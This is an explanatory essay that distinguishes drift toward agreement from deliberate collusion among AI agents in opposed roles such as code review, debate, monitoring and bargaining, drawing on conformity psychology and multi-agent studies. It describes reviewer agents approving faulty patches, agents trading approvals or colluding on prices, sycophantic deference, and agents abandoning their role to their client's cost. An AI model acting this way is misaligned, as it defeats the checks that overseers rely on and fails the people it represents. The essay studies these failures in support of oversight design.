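# Drift toward agreement versus deliberate collusion among AI agents in opposing roles

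## Opposed roles, entrainment and collusion: what the words mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading messages and files, using software tools and acting on the results. Developers often run several agents together and give them opposing jobs. In a debate, two agents argue for rival answers and a human or machine judge picks one. In code review, an author agent writes a change to a program and a reviewer agent looks for faults in it. In monitoring, one AI system (the monitor) scores, approves or flags the actions of another (the policy). In bargaining, a buyer agent and a seller agent each try to get the better price for the person they represent.

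An agent may well miss its own mistakes when it checks its work, and people cannot read everything that agents produce. As in courts and audits, a second agent with a duty to find fault supplies a check, provided that its approval depends on the quality of the work. Designers therefore try to keep the checker independent. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a paper on AI code review, includes instructions for a workflow in which each reviewer sees only the original request, the proposed change and its own prompt, never another reviewer's output. A "meta-reviewer" then weighs the evidence rather than counting votes, and the code's author gets at most two rounds of revision. The reviewer prompt in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) allows three verdicts (accept, reject, uncertain) and makes the results of running the code decisive. The reviewer may not reject a patch merely for being large.

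AI agents are nominally adversarial when their instructions require them to check, oppose or bargain against each other, whether or not they actually do. The opposition can fail because the agents imitate and defer to each other, or because they coordinate for a gain that their operators did not intend. Researchers have mostly studied these two failures separately, the first in multi-agent debate and the second in markets and oversight, so much of any comparison between them has to be inferred.

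### One transcript, four histories

Suppose an author agent submits a patch (a proposed change to a program's code). In round 1 the reviewer agent rejects it, saying the new code will crash when a user uploads an empty file. The two agents exchange messages, and in round 6 the reviewer approves the patch even though the code has not changed.

The author may have been right. Perhaps it pointed out in round 4 that another part of the program already rejects empty files, so the crash cannot happen, and the reviewer, which had missed this, corrected itself. The exchange of messages is meant to allow such corrections, and an operator who forbade reviewers to change their verdicts would reject good patches.

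Or the reviewer may have drifted. The author kept calling the crash "a known edge case". The reviewer adopted the phrase, then described the problem as minor, then stopped mentioning it. Neither agent introduced a new fact, and neither was trying to achieve anything by the change.

The reviewer may instead have favoured the author without being asked. In that case, it judged the patch faulty but let it through anyway, perhaps because the operator had announced that an author with too many rejections would be replaced. The author made no offer and may not know about the favour.

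The author and reviewer may instead have traded approvals. In that case, the author also reviews the reviewer's patches elsewhere in the project, and each has learned that the other returns approvals and rejections in kind. They may have agreed to this in another channel or never mentioned it.

The drift is entrainment and the trade is collusion. The unasked favour fits neither term well, because the reviewer knowingly abandons its role but the two agents have not coordinated.

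A reviewer's verdict may also change because it was unstable to begin with. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions separately, took the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, and put each question to each copy again under different conditions. In the no-peer control, where each copy reconsidered its answer without seeing any other copy's, about 37% of answers still changed. Strict conformity is when an agent whose answer was stable in this control adopts a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened with 29.3% of the stable answers.

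There were 960 such switches. In 349 the agent went from a wrong answer to the right one, in 295 from right to wrong, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. Counting every switch as a failure would therefore misjudge more than a third of them. The rates also vary widely by model. The share of answers that changed without any exposure to a peer ran from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Because of this variation, and because the experiment used quiz questions and a single round of exposure, the figures do not transfer to a six-round code review, though such a review would still need a baseline.

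Human reviewers present the same puzzle. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved it at higher rates over time. Among reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent, the average rise was 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin, which come from different companies. These similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than one company's code, although the overlap between agents was too small for a controlled test. Growing familiarity with a tool that deserved trust would produce this rise without any collusion, and so would fatigue.

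### Entrainment

The term "entrainment" comes from research on human conversation. When two people refer to the same object repeatedly, they typically converge on the same expression for it, which psychologists call lexical entrainment. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a study of how people understand such expressions, gives two possible explanations for this convergence, only one of which involves an agreement. The partners may simply be following precedent, reusing an expression because one of them used it before. Or they may have formed a "conceptual pact", a temporary and flexible agreement to see the object in a particular way. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark developed the idea of conceptual pacts in 1996.

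Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* that two speakers' mental representations become aligned at many levels through a largely automatic process, without the speakers having to agree on anything. Part of their evidence comes from a game in which two players in separate rooms described their positions in a maze to each other. Some pairs spoke in shapes ("upside down T shape"), while others counted squares along paths ("two along, two up"). The schemes were often idiosyncratic, but both members of a pair ended up with the same one. The proposed mechanism is priming, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce, and alignment at one level promotes alignment at the next, up to the speakers' picture of the situation. On this account, speakers have to work out what the other is thinking only when the automatic mechanism fails.

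Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, object to the word "automatic", arguing that even the most basic processes of speech perception draw on cognitive resources. Their objection is about mental effort, which is different from a plan to agree.

Pickering and Garrod distinguish coordination from alignment. Two people *coordinate* when they succeed at a joint activity, such as cutting wood with a two-handed saw. They are *aligned* when they hold the same representation. People can be aligned without cooperating. In Pickering and Garrod's example, a player who lies about a position in the maze would still describe the false position in the partner's terms. Opponents can therefore share a vocabulary and remain opponents, so a reviewer that picks up the phrase "edge case" has not conceded anything by doing so.

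Applied to AI agents, entrainment means drift toward a partner's wording, stance or role through imitation or deference, with no plan to agree. Psychologists use the term more narrowly, to cover language and how people understand a situation but not their verdicts on someone's work. Research on humans cannot settle whether adopting another agent's wording leads an AI reviewer to adopt its verdict too, so this has to be tested on AI systems.

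### Conformity and sycophancy

Deference has a separate literature, which begins with Asch's (1956) *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Asch seated one student in a group, usually with seven to nine others, and asked each in turn to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were in on the experiment. On twelve of the eighteen rounds they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and they had been told not to argue. Students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, while the 123 students tested in groups were wrong on 36.8% of those twelve rounds. About a quarter of them never yielded, and about a quarter yielded on eight or more of the twelve.

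Asch wrote that attributing the result of his experiment to "conformity" is "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation". The same caution applies when a reviewer agent comes to agree with the author, because calling the change "conformity" doesn't identify its cause.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) proposed two causes of conformity. Normative influence leads a person to conform to another's positive expectations, or in other words to fit in. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but a person may say things they disbelieve in order to please, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree. The second case matters most for agents in opposed roles, because instructing an agent to be adversarial does not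 stop it from treating its opponent's statements as evidence.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction by rebuilding Asch's experiment in several forms. Students sitting face to face averaged 7.08 errors in the direction of the group over two series of lines. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pushbutton averaged 5.92. People judging alone made almost no errors, so Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors as a sign that students still treated the others' answers as information. They then told students behind the same partitions that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, yet errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Students who wrote down their own judgment before seeing the others' made far fewer errors.

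Both kinds of influence have rough counterparts in language models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a stated view whether or not it is right. *BeliefShift* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the first systematic analysis, which found the tendency especially in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as the machine version of normative influence. It also describes an "uncertainty-driven conformity", in which a model with no strong view of its own defers to whoever has stated one, especially an apparent expert.

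The parallel is limited, since a model doesn't face social disapproval in person, but it has a practical use. A reviewer agent that yields because training has rewarded agreeable answers has a different problem from one that yields because it cannot tell whether the patch works. A test result might help the second agent but do little for the first. Both cases count as entrainment because neither agent has a plan to agree.

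### Collusion

In ordinary speech, collusion means a secret deal. Economists use the word more precisely, and rivals charging the same high price is not enough to count. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of a government that imposes a price floor after one firm lobbies for it. Prices end up above the competitive level, although no one has colluded.

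Under Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high-price outcome and punish it for departing. The simplest such strategy, which economists formalise in models of repeated pricing, is to charge the high price as long as everyone else has done so and to drop to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. Undercutting would bring a firm extra profit immediately, but the firm holds back because it expects its rivals to retaliate later. Harrington describes this as a self-enforcing contract. No court enforces it, so the penalty has to be credible and severe enough to deter undercutting.

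Under this definition, AI agents can collude without communicating or having minds. Explicit collusion rests on stated agreement, while tacit collusion depends only on the parties watching and responding to each other's actions. This difference matters greatly in American law, since courts look for communication before they find a violation. Harrington doubts that courts would find a "meeting of minds" between two pricing programs, and cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. But a program can contain a rule that rewards and punishes whether or not it understands anything, and on Harrington's account two programs with such rules can collude. As a working definition, collusion between AI agents is deliberate when each agent's conduct depends on how it expects the other to respond.

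Outside markets, collusion needs to be defined more broadly, as coordination between agents toward a gain that their operators or rules exclude. In the code review, that gain is approval of a patch that does not merit it. Applying Harrington's condition means determining whether the author would have started rejecting the reviewer's patches if the reviewer had held firm in round 6. A transcript will rarely show this, because when collusion works, no agent defects and so none is punished.

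*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of cooperating agents, uses a quantity λ for collusion, which is either read off the agents' prompts (λ_spec) or estimated from their conversations and actions (λ_emp). Collusion is "unprompted" when λ_spec = 0 and λ_emp > 0, meaning that the agents' behaviour shows collusion their prompts did not call for. In the reverse case, collusion on paper, the prompts call for collusion but the behaviour shows almost none. Comparing the two values is a good way to find out whether the operator asked for the result. It does not by itself show why the agents departed from the common objective, and drift could presumably affect λ_emp too.

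### Different causes, hidden intentions

Entrainment works through what an agent reads, while collusion works through what it expects its partner to do. If that is right, the two failures need different detection and different remedies. Bringing in a reviewer with no memory of the conversation should undo drift, but it may do little about collusion if the new reviewer can work out for itself that approvals are worth trading. Removing the author's power over the reviewer's patches should end a trade of approvals but leave drift unchanged. The claim could turn out to be false, for instance if one remedy worked equally well on both failures, or if agents moved from one to the other so easily that the distinction had no practical use.

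Deliberate collusion is hard to test for, mainly because nobody observes intention directly. Harrington gives the example of two petrol stations that repeatedly raise their prices together. A rise in the price of crude oil may have increased both stations' costs, or one station may have raised its price as an invitation and the other accepted. The prices are identical either way, and an investigator cannot see what the managers were thinking. Harrington is more hopeful about software, because an investigator can in principle inspect its strategy, either by reading the code or by feeding the program invented market data and watching how its prices respond. He concedes that reading the code will not work for the learning algorithms that matter most, so those have to be tested with invented data.

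Language models are even harder to inspect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing experiments with language-model agents and say they do not identify the mechanism by which the agents collude. The agents' written reasoning offers only "suggestive patterns". Keppo, Li and colleagues instead judge collusion by whether prices settle down and are above the competitive level. They argue that this outcome is what harms consumers and that enforcement against tacit collusion already targets conduct. This standard may be enough for a regulator, but it is looser than Harrington's and can fail to distinguish drift from collusion, since two sellers that merely copied each other's price increases could meet both criteria.

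The conformity researchers faced the same obstacle with people and got around it by changing the situation. Deutsch and Gerard could not observe a wish to fit in directly, so they hid the students from one another, then made them a team, and counted the errors each time. When questioned afterwards, seven of the fifteen students in the team condition mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others, while nobody did in the condition without a team.

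## How agents slip into each other's language and role

A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from its transcript. To write its next message, an agent rereads the exchange, starting with the system prompt (the text that sets its role), and predicts what comes next one word fragment at a time. An agent told to haggle for a hotel guest is therefore extending a document in which the hotel has written about half the dialogue.

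The usual explanation of drift is that the model gives its role instruction less weight as the partner's messages fill more of the transcript, and a habit of accommodating others, learned from training with human users, leads it to adopt the partner's language and role. With a 200-word instruction and 150-word messages, the instruction falls from 40% of the text after one exchange to 8% after eight. Experiments partly support the claim that the instruction loses weight, but the contribution of training is mostly conjecture.

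### The fading instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds under different system prompts. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round they replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer obeyed the prompt. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the tested agent gradually stopped obeying its own prompt and began to obey its partner's, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

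In a smaller model of the same family, Li and colleagues tracked attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text. The share going to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If longer text simply diluted attention, the share would have fallen steadily with every new word, whoever wrote it, so the partner's text seems to have a particular effect. Li and colleagues say they have shown only that drift and falling attention occur together.

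Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, comes closer to a causal test. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far the models' internal states still differed after *t* tokens (word fragments). The difference shrank roughly as *t*^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, a text ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference. Raising attention to the prompt stopped this decay in models early in their training. A mild boost also made models follow instructions better, although they began to repeat the instruction in their replies. The main measurements used encyclopaedia text, so the experiment shows how a prompt's effect fades but gives little evidence about an opponent's influence.

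Tests of longer conversations give mixed support to the fading account. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for standing instructions, average accuracy on a single instruction fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50. When the testers replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, as the account predicts. But *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that 88% of Gemini Flash-Lite's five-turn decline under pressure came at turn 2, while GPT-5.4 did not decline at all. Flash-Lite broke constraints that it could still recall when asked.

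Shortening the transcript does not always help either. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far 23 models drifted from their usual persona in long coding sessions, and found that compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation, did not reliably reset them. Drift also varies with subject matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found only slight drift in conversations about coding and writing, and the most in therapy and philosophy. Apparent drift may sometimes come from a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites a report that resuming a session in the coding tool Claude Code does not restore a custom system prompt, so the agent would continue without those instructions.

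### Echoing between buyers and sellers

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents with competing interests, and they use "echoing" to mean that an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner's. The agents exchanged only messages, and neither could see the other's instructions, tools or scoring rule (its utility). In the sample prompt for hotel booking, the customer agent gains a point for every dollar it pays below $150 a night and loses one for every dollar above. It also gains five points for Wi-Fi and three each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel agent earns ten points for a booking and a tenth of a point per dollar of profit, with bonuses for larger beds and extra amenities.

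Two other domains, car sales and supply-chain purchasing, had the same structure, and a fourth was a medical consultation with nothing to sell. Combining 22 customer agents with three seller agents gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that buyer and seller interests were not strictly opposed. When a guest pays extra for a room with a view, both the guest and the hotel may be better off, so easy agreement between the agents is not in itself a sign of failure.

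One hotel conversation, between a customer agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and a hotel agent running on GPT-4o, went wrong as the deal was closing. The hotel agent offered to add late checkout to a $140 room for another $20 and asked whether the customer wanted to proceed. The customer agent replied, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you," listed the room's features, and asked whether it could help with anything else or whether the hotel would like to finalise the booking. It had never accepted the offer, only put the hotel's own question back to it, but the hotel agent took this as a yes and confirmed the room at $160. If the customer agent had the $150 budget from the sample prompt, the late checkout turned a $10 saving into a $10 overspend, a net loss of 17 points.

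To count such cases, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each completed conversation and report whether an agent had taken on the other's role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened. They checked this judge against human reviewers on 150 conversations and found 91.1% agreement. But the reviewers worked from the same written criteria as the judge, so the agreement shows that the criteria are usable, not that they capture the right thing. The totals also depend on which model is the judge. On a sample where GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, GPT-4.1 found it in 46%.

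Echoing rates ran from 5% to 70% depending on the model and domain. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every transactional domain, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply-chain purchasing to 58% in car sales. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which are generally much weaker, averaged only about 10%, so capability alone does not explain the differences. In the medical consultations, most models did not echo at all, though Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates differ so much that they are a poor guide to newer models.

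Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The judge placed the first echo at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, so the typical slip came shortly before the end. This timing is consistent with an instruction losing influence as the transcript grows. But the end is also when somebody has to confirm the booking and thank the guest, which is normally the seller's job. The stage of the sale might therefore matter as much as the length of the transcript, and the experiment does not separate them.

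An operator who checked only whether sales were completed would have missed this echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues searched for it only in runs that ended in a completed sale, which were about 93% of all runs. Their findings show that agents can drift from their roles and still complete a sale, but not that drifting agents complete sales as often as others.

### Prompts and a stated role

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether better instructions could prevent echoing, using three versions of the prompt. The minimal version only told the agent that it was a customer agent booking a room. The behavioural version added that it should act like someone who needs a room and wants the best value. The "identity boundary" version added that the agent represented only the customer and bore no responsibility for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed at high rates under all three,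 and the OpenAI models responded inconsistently.

Changing the format of the replies worked better. The agents had to fill in two fields, a short description of their own role and then the message, and the software passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The test left out the Gemini models, including the one that echoed most often, because they could not combine tools with this format, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the rates for the full set of models.

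A cruder reminder failed. Every few turns, the software added a restatement of the role to the agent's most recent message in the transcript. The agents treated it as part of their normal writing style. One customer agent copied the reminder without acting on it. It told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, then ended the message with the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and a line saying that it was a customer agent.

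The two-field format may have worked better because the agent itself has to state its role immediately before it writes the message, so the role is the most recent thing in its context. The failed reminder was in an old message, which often came after the agent had already slipped. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Copying the partner or reverting to the assistant

A customer agent that starts offering help to the hotel agent may have fallen back into the helpful role that chatbots learn in training. The word "echoing" implies that it is copying the hotel agent, but the two could sound alike without any copying, because a hotel clerk offering help sounds much like a chatbot.

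Several details support this reading. In one supply-chain conversation, the seller said that it had no details of a battery cell in its catalogue. The customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3, responded with a full sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, although it had no offer to imitate. In its written reasoning, a Gemini customer agent referred to a "user" who would not care about its score, as though it were serving someone, but only the hotel was reading its messages. The code for the failed reminder shows that the software labelled each agent's own messages as the "assistant's", which probably did not help a model remember that it was the customer. Dialogue formats that keep the speakers distinct may reduce this confusion.

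Models slip in the same direction when their partner isn't trying to sell anything. Developers test chatbots with language models that simulate human users, and *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews several studies in which these simulated users became long-winded, polite and overly cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model trained to play the user, which kept to that role better than assistant models that had only been told to play it. Training can therefore make a role easier or harder to hold, which supports the idea that it contributes to drift.

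Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that customer agents echo more than sellers because training favours the service provider's role. Their design weakens this comparison, since the customers ran on 22 different model settings while the sellers ran on three, chosen partly because they seldom echoed. A fairer test would give the same models both roles equally often. If sellers then echoed as readily as customers, imitation would be a better explanation than training.

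Entrainment is drift toward a partner, so it does not include reverting to the assistant role, which is drift toward the model's own habits. A code reviewer that reverted might start fixing the author's patch instead of judging it, regardless of what the author had written.

There is also some evidence against the idea that training makes models copy more. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) took everyday human conversations in which a language model had replaced one speaker, and counted how often the model reused grammatical structures from the human's previous turn. The eight models trained to follow instructions all reused more than their counterparts without that training. But they also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, because their replies contained more structures that could match. With reply size held constant,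 their odds of reusing a given structure were about 40% lower. The study covers grammar in short replies, and a model could copy little grammar and still give up its role.

### Loops and misleading scores

Two models can converge even when they have no roles to abandon and see little of the conversation. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, both base models (trained to continue text but not to act as assistants). Each received only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens, and continued it. From 50 different opening sentences, 35 conversations became repetitive within 25 turns. One began with a remark about train stations at night and ended up as a list of places, starting with "I like to go to the local grocery store" and continuing with the pharmacy, the post office, the library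 and so on.

Copying from recent text is enough to explain these loops. Fading instructions and training to please can't be the cause, because the models had neither instructions nor such training. But the study didn't test whether a model continuing its own output would fall into the same kind of list, so the partner may not have mattered either. The models were old and the set-up was artificial, and later training and role prompts may suppress or redirect this tendency.

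Repetition is also hard to interpret. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) had a designer agent and a programmer agent write a game in C based on the Fibonacci sequence. The designer was supposed to make suggestions and the programmer to reply only with code, for up to 10,000 iterations. The researchers tested 12 pairs of models and scored how closely the two agents' messages matched using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording. A high score could mean the programmer was following the design, but a score stuck at 1.0 meant it was repeating the designer word for word.

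A score of 1.0 did not guarantee good work. DeepSeek-R1 paired with itself and Qwen3 paired with DeepSeek-R1 both scored 1.0. The first pair was the only one of the twelve to produce a correct game and keep it correct to the end. The second started with a correct game but no longer had one after three iterations.

Other measures of success were also misleading. Two copies of Qwen3 kept to their roles, matched each other closely without constant repetition, and wrote code that compiled every time, but they never produced the game. In the successful DeepSeek-R1 pair, only 3.29% of turns contained code that compiled, largely because the agents were exchanging instructions for compiling and running the program. In two other pairs, the designer and programmer swapped roles after a few iterations.

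Basu and colleagues used a single task and ran each pair only twice, so their ranking of models means little. The designer and programmer also shared a goal, unlike a buyer and a seller. But the mismatch between scores shows that heavy repetition and correct work can occur together, so judging a code review by its transcript can be misleading.

### Style, role and verdict

In a code review, the reviewer agent might change its style by adopting the author's phrase "edge case", its role by starting to defend the patch to others, or its verdict by approving the patch. Each change can happen without the others. For instance, a reviewer can stay in role and still approve bad code.

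Language models drift toward each other's style on some measures but not others. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different ways of speaking and had them discuss what makes a good day. The copies' sentence structures grew more alike over the conversation, about as much as in human telephone calls. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) compared how complex the speakers' sentences were and found no significant convergence in dialogues involving language models when it applied the same measure to both speakers.

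*Echoing* includes cases in which a customer agent drifted out of its role and still got its client a good price. In a car sale, the seller asked $35,500 and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent slipped into the dealer's role and announced that it could "include the backup camera" for a total of $35,000. The seller agreed, so the client saved $1,000. In a hotel booking, a Gemini-2.5-Pro customer agent secured a room for $140 with breakfast and late checkout, and only afterwards told the hotel agent that "we look forward to welcoming you". Shekkizhar and colleagues' example of an agent that stayed in role is a Claude customer that agreed to pay $175 for a room with breakfast. Under the scoring rule in the sample prompt, the Gemini agent would earn 21 points and the Claude agent would lose 17, assuming that both had the same budget. These examples show that an echoing rate does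 not measure how badly agents serve their clients, although a few hand-picked conversations cannot show that drift is harmless.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured several kinds of drift in debates where one agent was assigned to support a controversial proposal and the other to oppose it, for 20 turns on each of 20 topics. They compared the agents' messages using embeddings, which represent each text as a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer than the final messages the same models wrote when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least and drew its partners toward its habit of commenting on the conversation.

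After every turn, the agents also filled in a questionnaire about their stance. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral whichever side they had been given, and some GPT opponents became supporters. Grok's messages grew more like its partners' while its stance stayed extreme, so similar wording came with a softer stance in some models but not in others. Models with no assigned side also settled on characteristic positions of their own, so a GPT opponent that becomes a supporter may be yielding to its partner or returning to the position it would have taken anyway.

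None of these studies shows that drift in style causes drift in role, or that either one changes a verdict. Hao and colleagues counted how often agents changed their answers after exposure to a peer, but those agents had no opposing roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced role drift with the two-field format but did not report whether the customers then got better deals. To test whether style affects the verdict, an experimenter could rewrite an author agent's messages in neutral wording before the reviewer reads them, without changing the facts or arguments, and see whether the reviewer approves fewer faulty patches.

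## How debaters and critics give way to their peers

In a typical multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Unlike a buyer and a seller, or the two sides in Ko and Geiping's debates, these agents have no assigned position to defend, and they disagree only because they happened to answer differently. An agent can give way without echoing because it has no role to abandon. Most of the questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a revision improved an answer.

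### From independent answers to a vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual debate procedure. In the first round, each agent sees only the question and writes an answer with its reasons. In each later round, the agent sees the question again with all the agents' previous responses, including its own, and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

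Suppose three agents answer a multiple-choice question and the right answer is B. If two choose C and one chooses B, an immediate vote gives C, and debate helps only if the lone agent persuades at least one of the others. If two choose B and one chooses C, an immediate vote gives B, and debate can only preserve that result or spoil it. Debate therefore improves on an immediate vote only if right minorities persuade wrong majorities more often than wrong minorities persuade right majorities.

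Agents start deferring to their peers when they revise their answers. The standard prompt describes the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for "an updated answer", which presents the peers as advisers and hints that the answer should change. Revision also affects the majority vote, which works well when voters make their mistakes independently. Once agents have read each other's answers, their mistakes are no longer independent.

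### Disagreements that collapse

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of how debates fail. Both apply to debates that start with what they call positive disagreement, where the agents disagree and at least one is right. One, the disagreement collapse rate, is the share of these debates that do not end with every agent giving the right answer.

For example, suppose two agents answer 100 questions, and on 20 of them one agent is right and the other wrong. After the last round, both are right on 8 of the 20. They share a wrong answer on 6, give two different wrong answers on 1, and remain split between right and wrong on 5. The disagreement collapse rate is (6 + 1 + 5) / 20, or 60%. Only 6 of the 12 failures are wrong agreements, and on the 5 questions that remained split, both agents may have kept their original answers. A high rate can therefore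 occur when agents keep their answers as well as when they defer to each other.

The negative agreement rate is meant to measure how often an agent in a disagreement abandons a right answer by the next round. If one agent holds the right answer in 10 disagreements and has dropped it by the next round in 3 of them, its rate is 30%. Yao and colleagues give a slightly different formula, which counts disagreements after which no agent is right. If the two agents swapped answers, one would have abandoned a right answer, but the formula would not count it.

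Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. With two agents and no judge, the collapse rate was 55–63% on MMLU Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA. With three agents, it fell to 27–37% and 43–52%. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups resist sycophancy better. Another possible reason is that when three agents disagree, two of them are often right from the start.

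Two-agent debates matched or did worse than the best single agent. Three-agent debates gained between 2 and 7 percentage points on MMLU Pro, but voting may account for the gain, because they were compared with one agent answering alone rather than with a vote among three agents that had never talked.

To find out whether sycophancy caused the collapses, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, these scores correlated with the negative agreement rate (r = 0.90). Some of this correlation comes from the scoring method, though, because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. An agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer will tend to raise both measures.

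They also assigned temperaments through eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 81.98% and 83.87% across combinations of temperaments, and did worst when both were peacemakers. They scored 83.62% with no assigned temperament, so the best of 45 settings beat the default by only a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Debates between Qwen and Llama varied more, from 78.95% to 82.06%, against a default of 81.00%.

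Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but their evidence is uneven. The Qwen–Llama debates on CommonsenseQA went best when both agents were troublemakers. The results do show that two very agreeable agents perform poorly together.

Adding a judge raised the Qwen pair's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 83.62% to 86.65% and cut its collapse rate from 82% to 41%. The collapse rate fell partly because of how collapse is counted. Persistent disagreement counts as collapse when there is no judge, but it cannot occur when a judge has to pick an answer. The judge's temperament made little difference to accuracy.

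### Right answers abandoned

Wynn and colleagues used a stricter baseline, comparing each group's majority vote before debate with its majority vote afterwards. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated 100 questions from each of three sets over two rounds, with five repetitions.

On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. The largest loss came on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU Pro, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On the same questions, a group with one agent from each of the three models rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, and the models are all small and old by current standards.

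Across all the debates, agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for correct answers. The prompt did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them. This would make sense if agents yielded because they took their peers' answers as evidence, since they would already believe they were moving toward the right answer.

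A lone agent with the right answer may also have been unsure of it before seeing its peers' answers. Hard questions make agents both disagree with each other and change their own answers when asked again. Wynn and colleagues did not measure how often the agents would have switched if asked again alone.

### Subtracting the changes that need no peer

Hao and colleagues' no-peer control supplies this baseline. Their five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 disputed MMLU-Pro questions make 5,200 agent-question pairs. They reran each pair three times from the same starting answer: once without peers (the control), once showing the agent only its peers' answers (their stances), and once showing it their answers and reasoning. They then sorted the pairs by outcome.

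| Response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed with no peer present | 1,923 |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing stances (strict conformity) | 960 |
| Stable alone and against stances, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing reasoning | 487 |
| Other changes, mostly to an answer no peer had given | 143 |
| Never changed | 1,687 |

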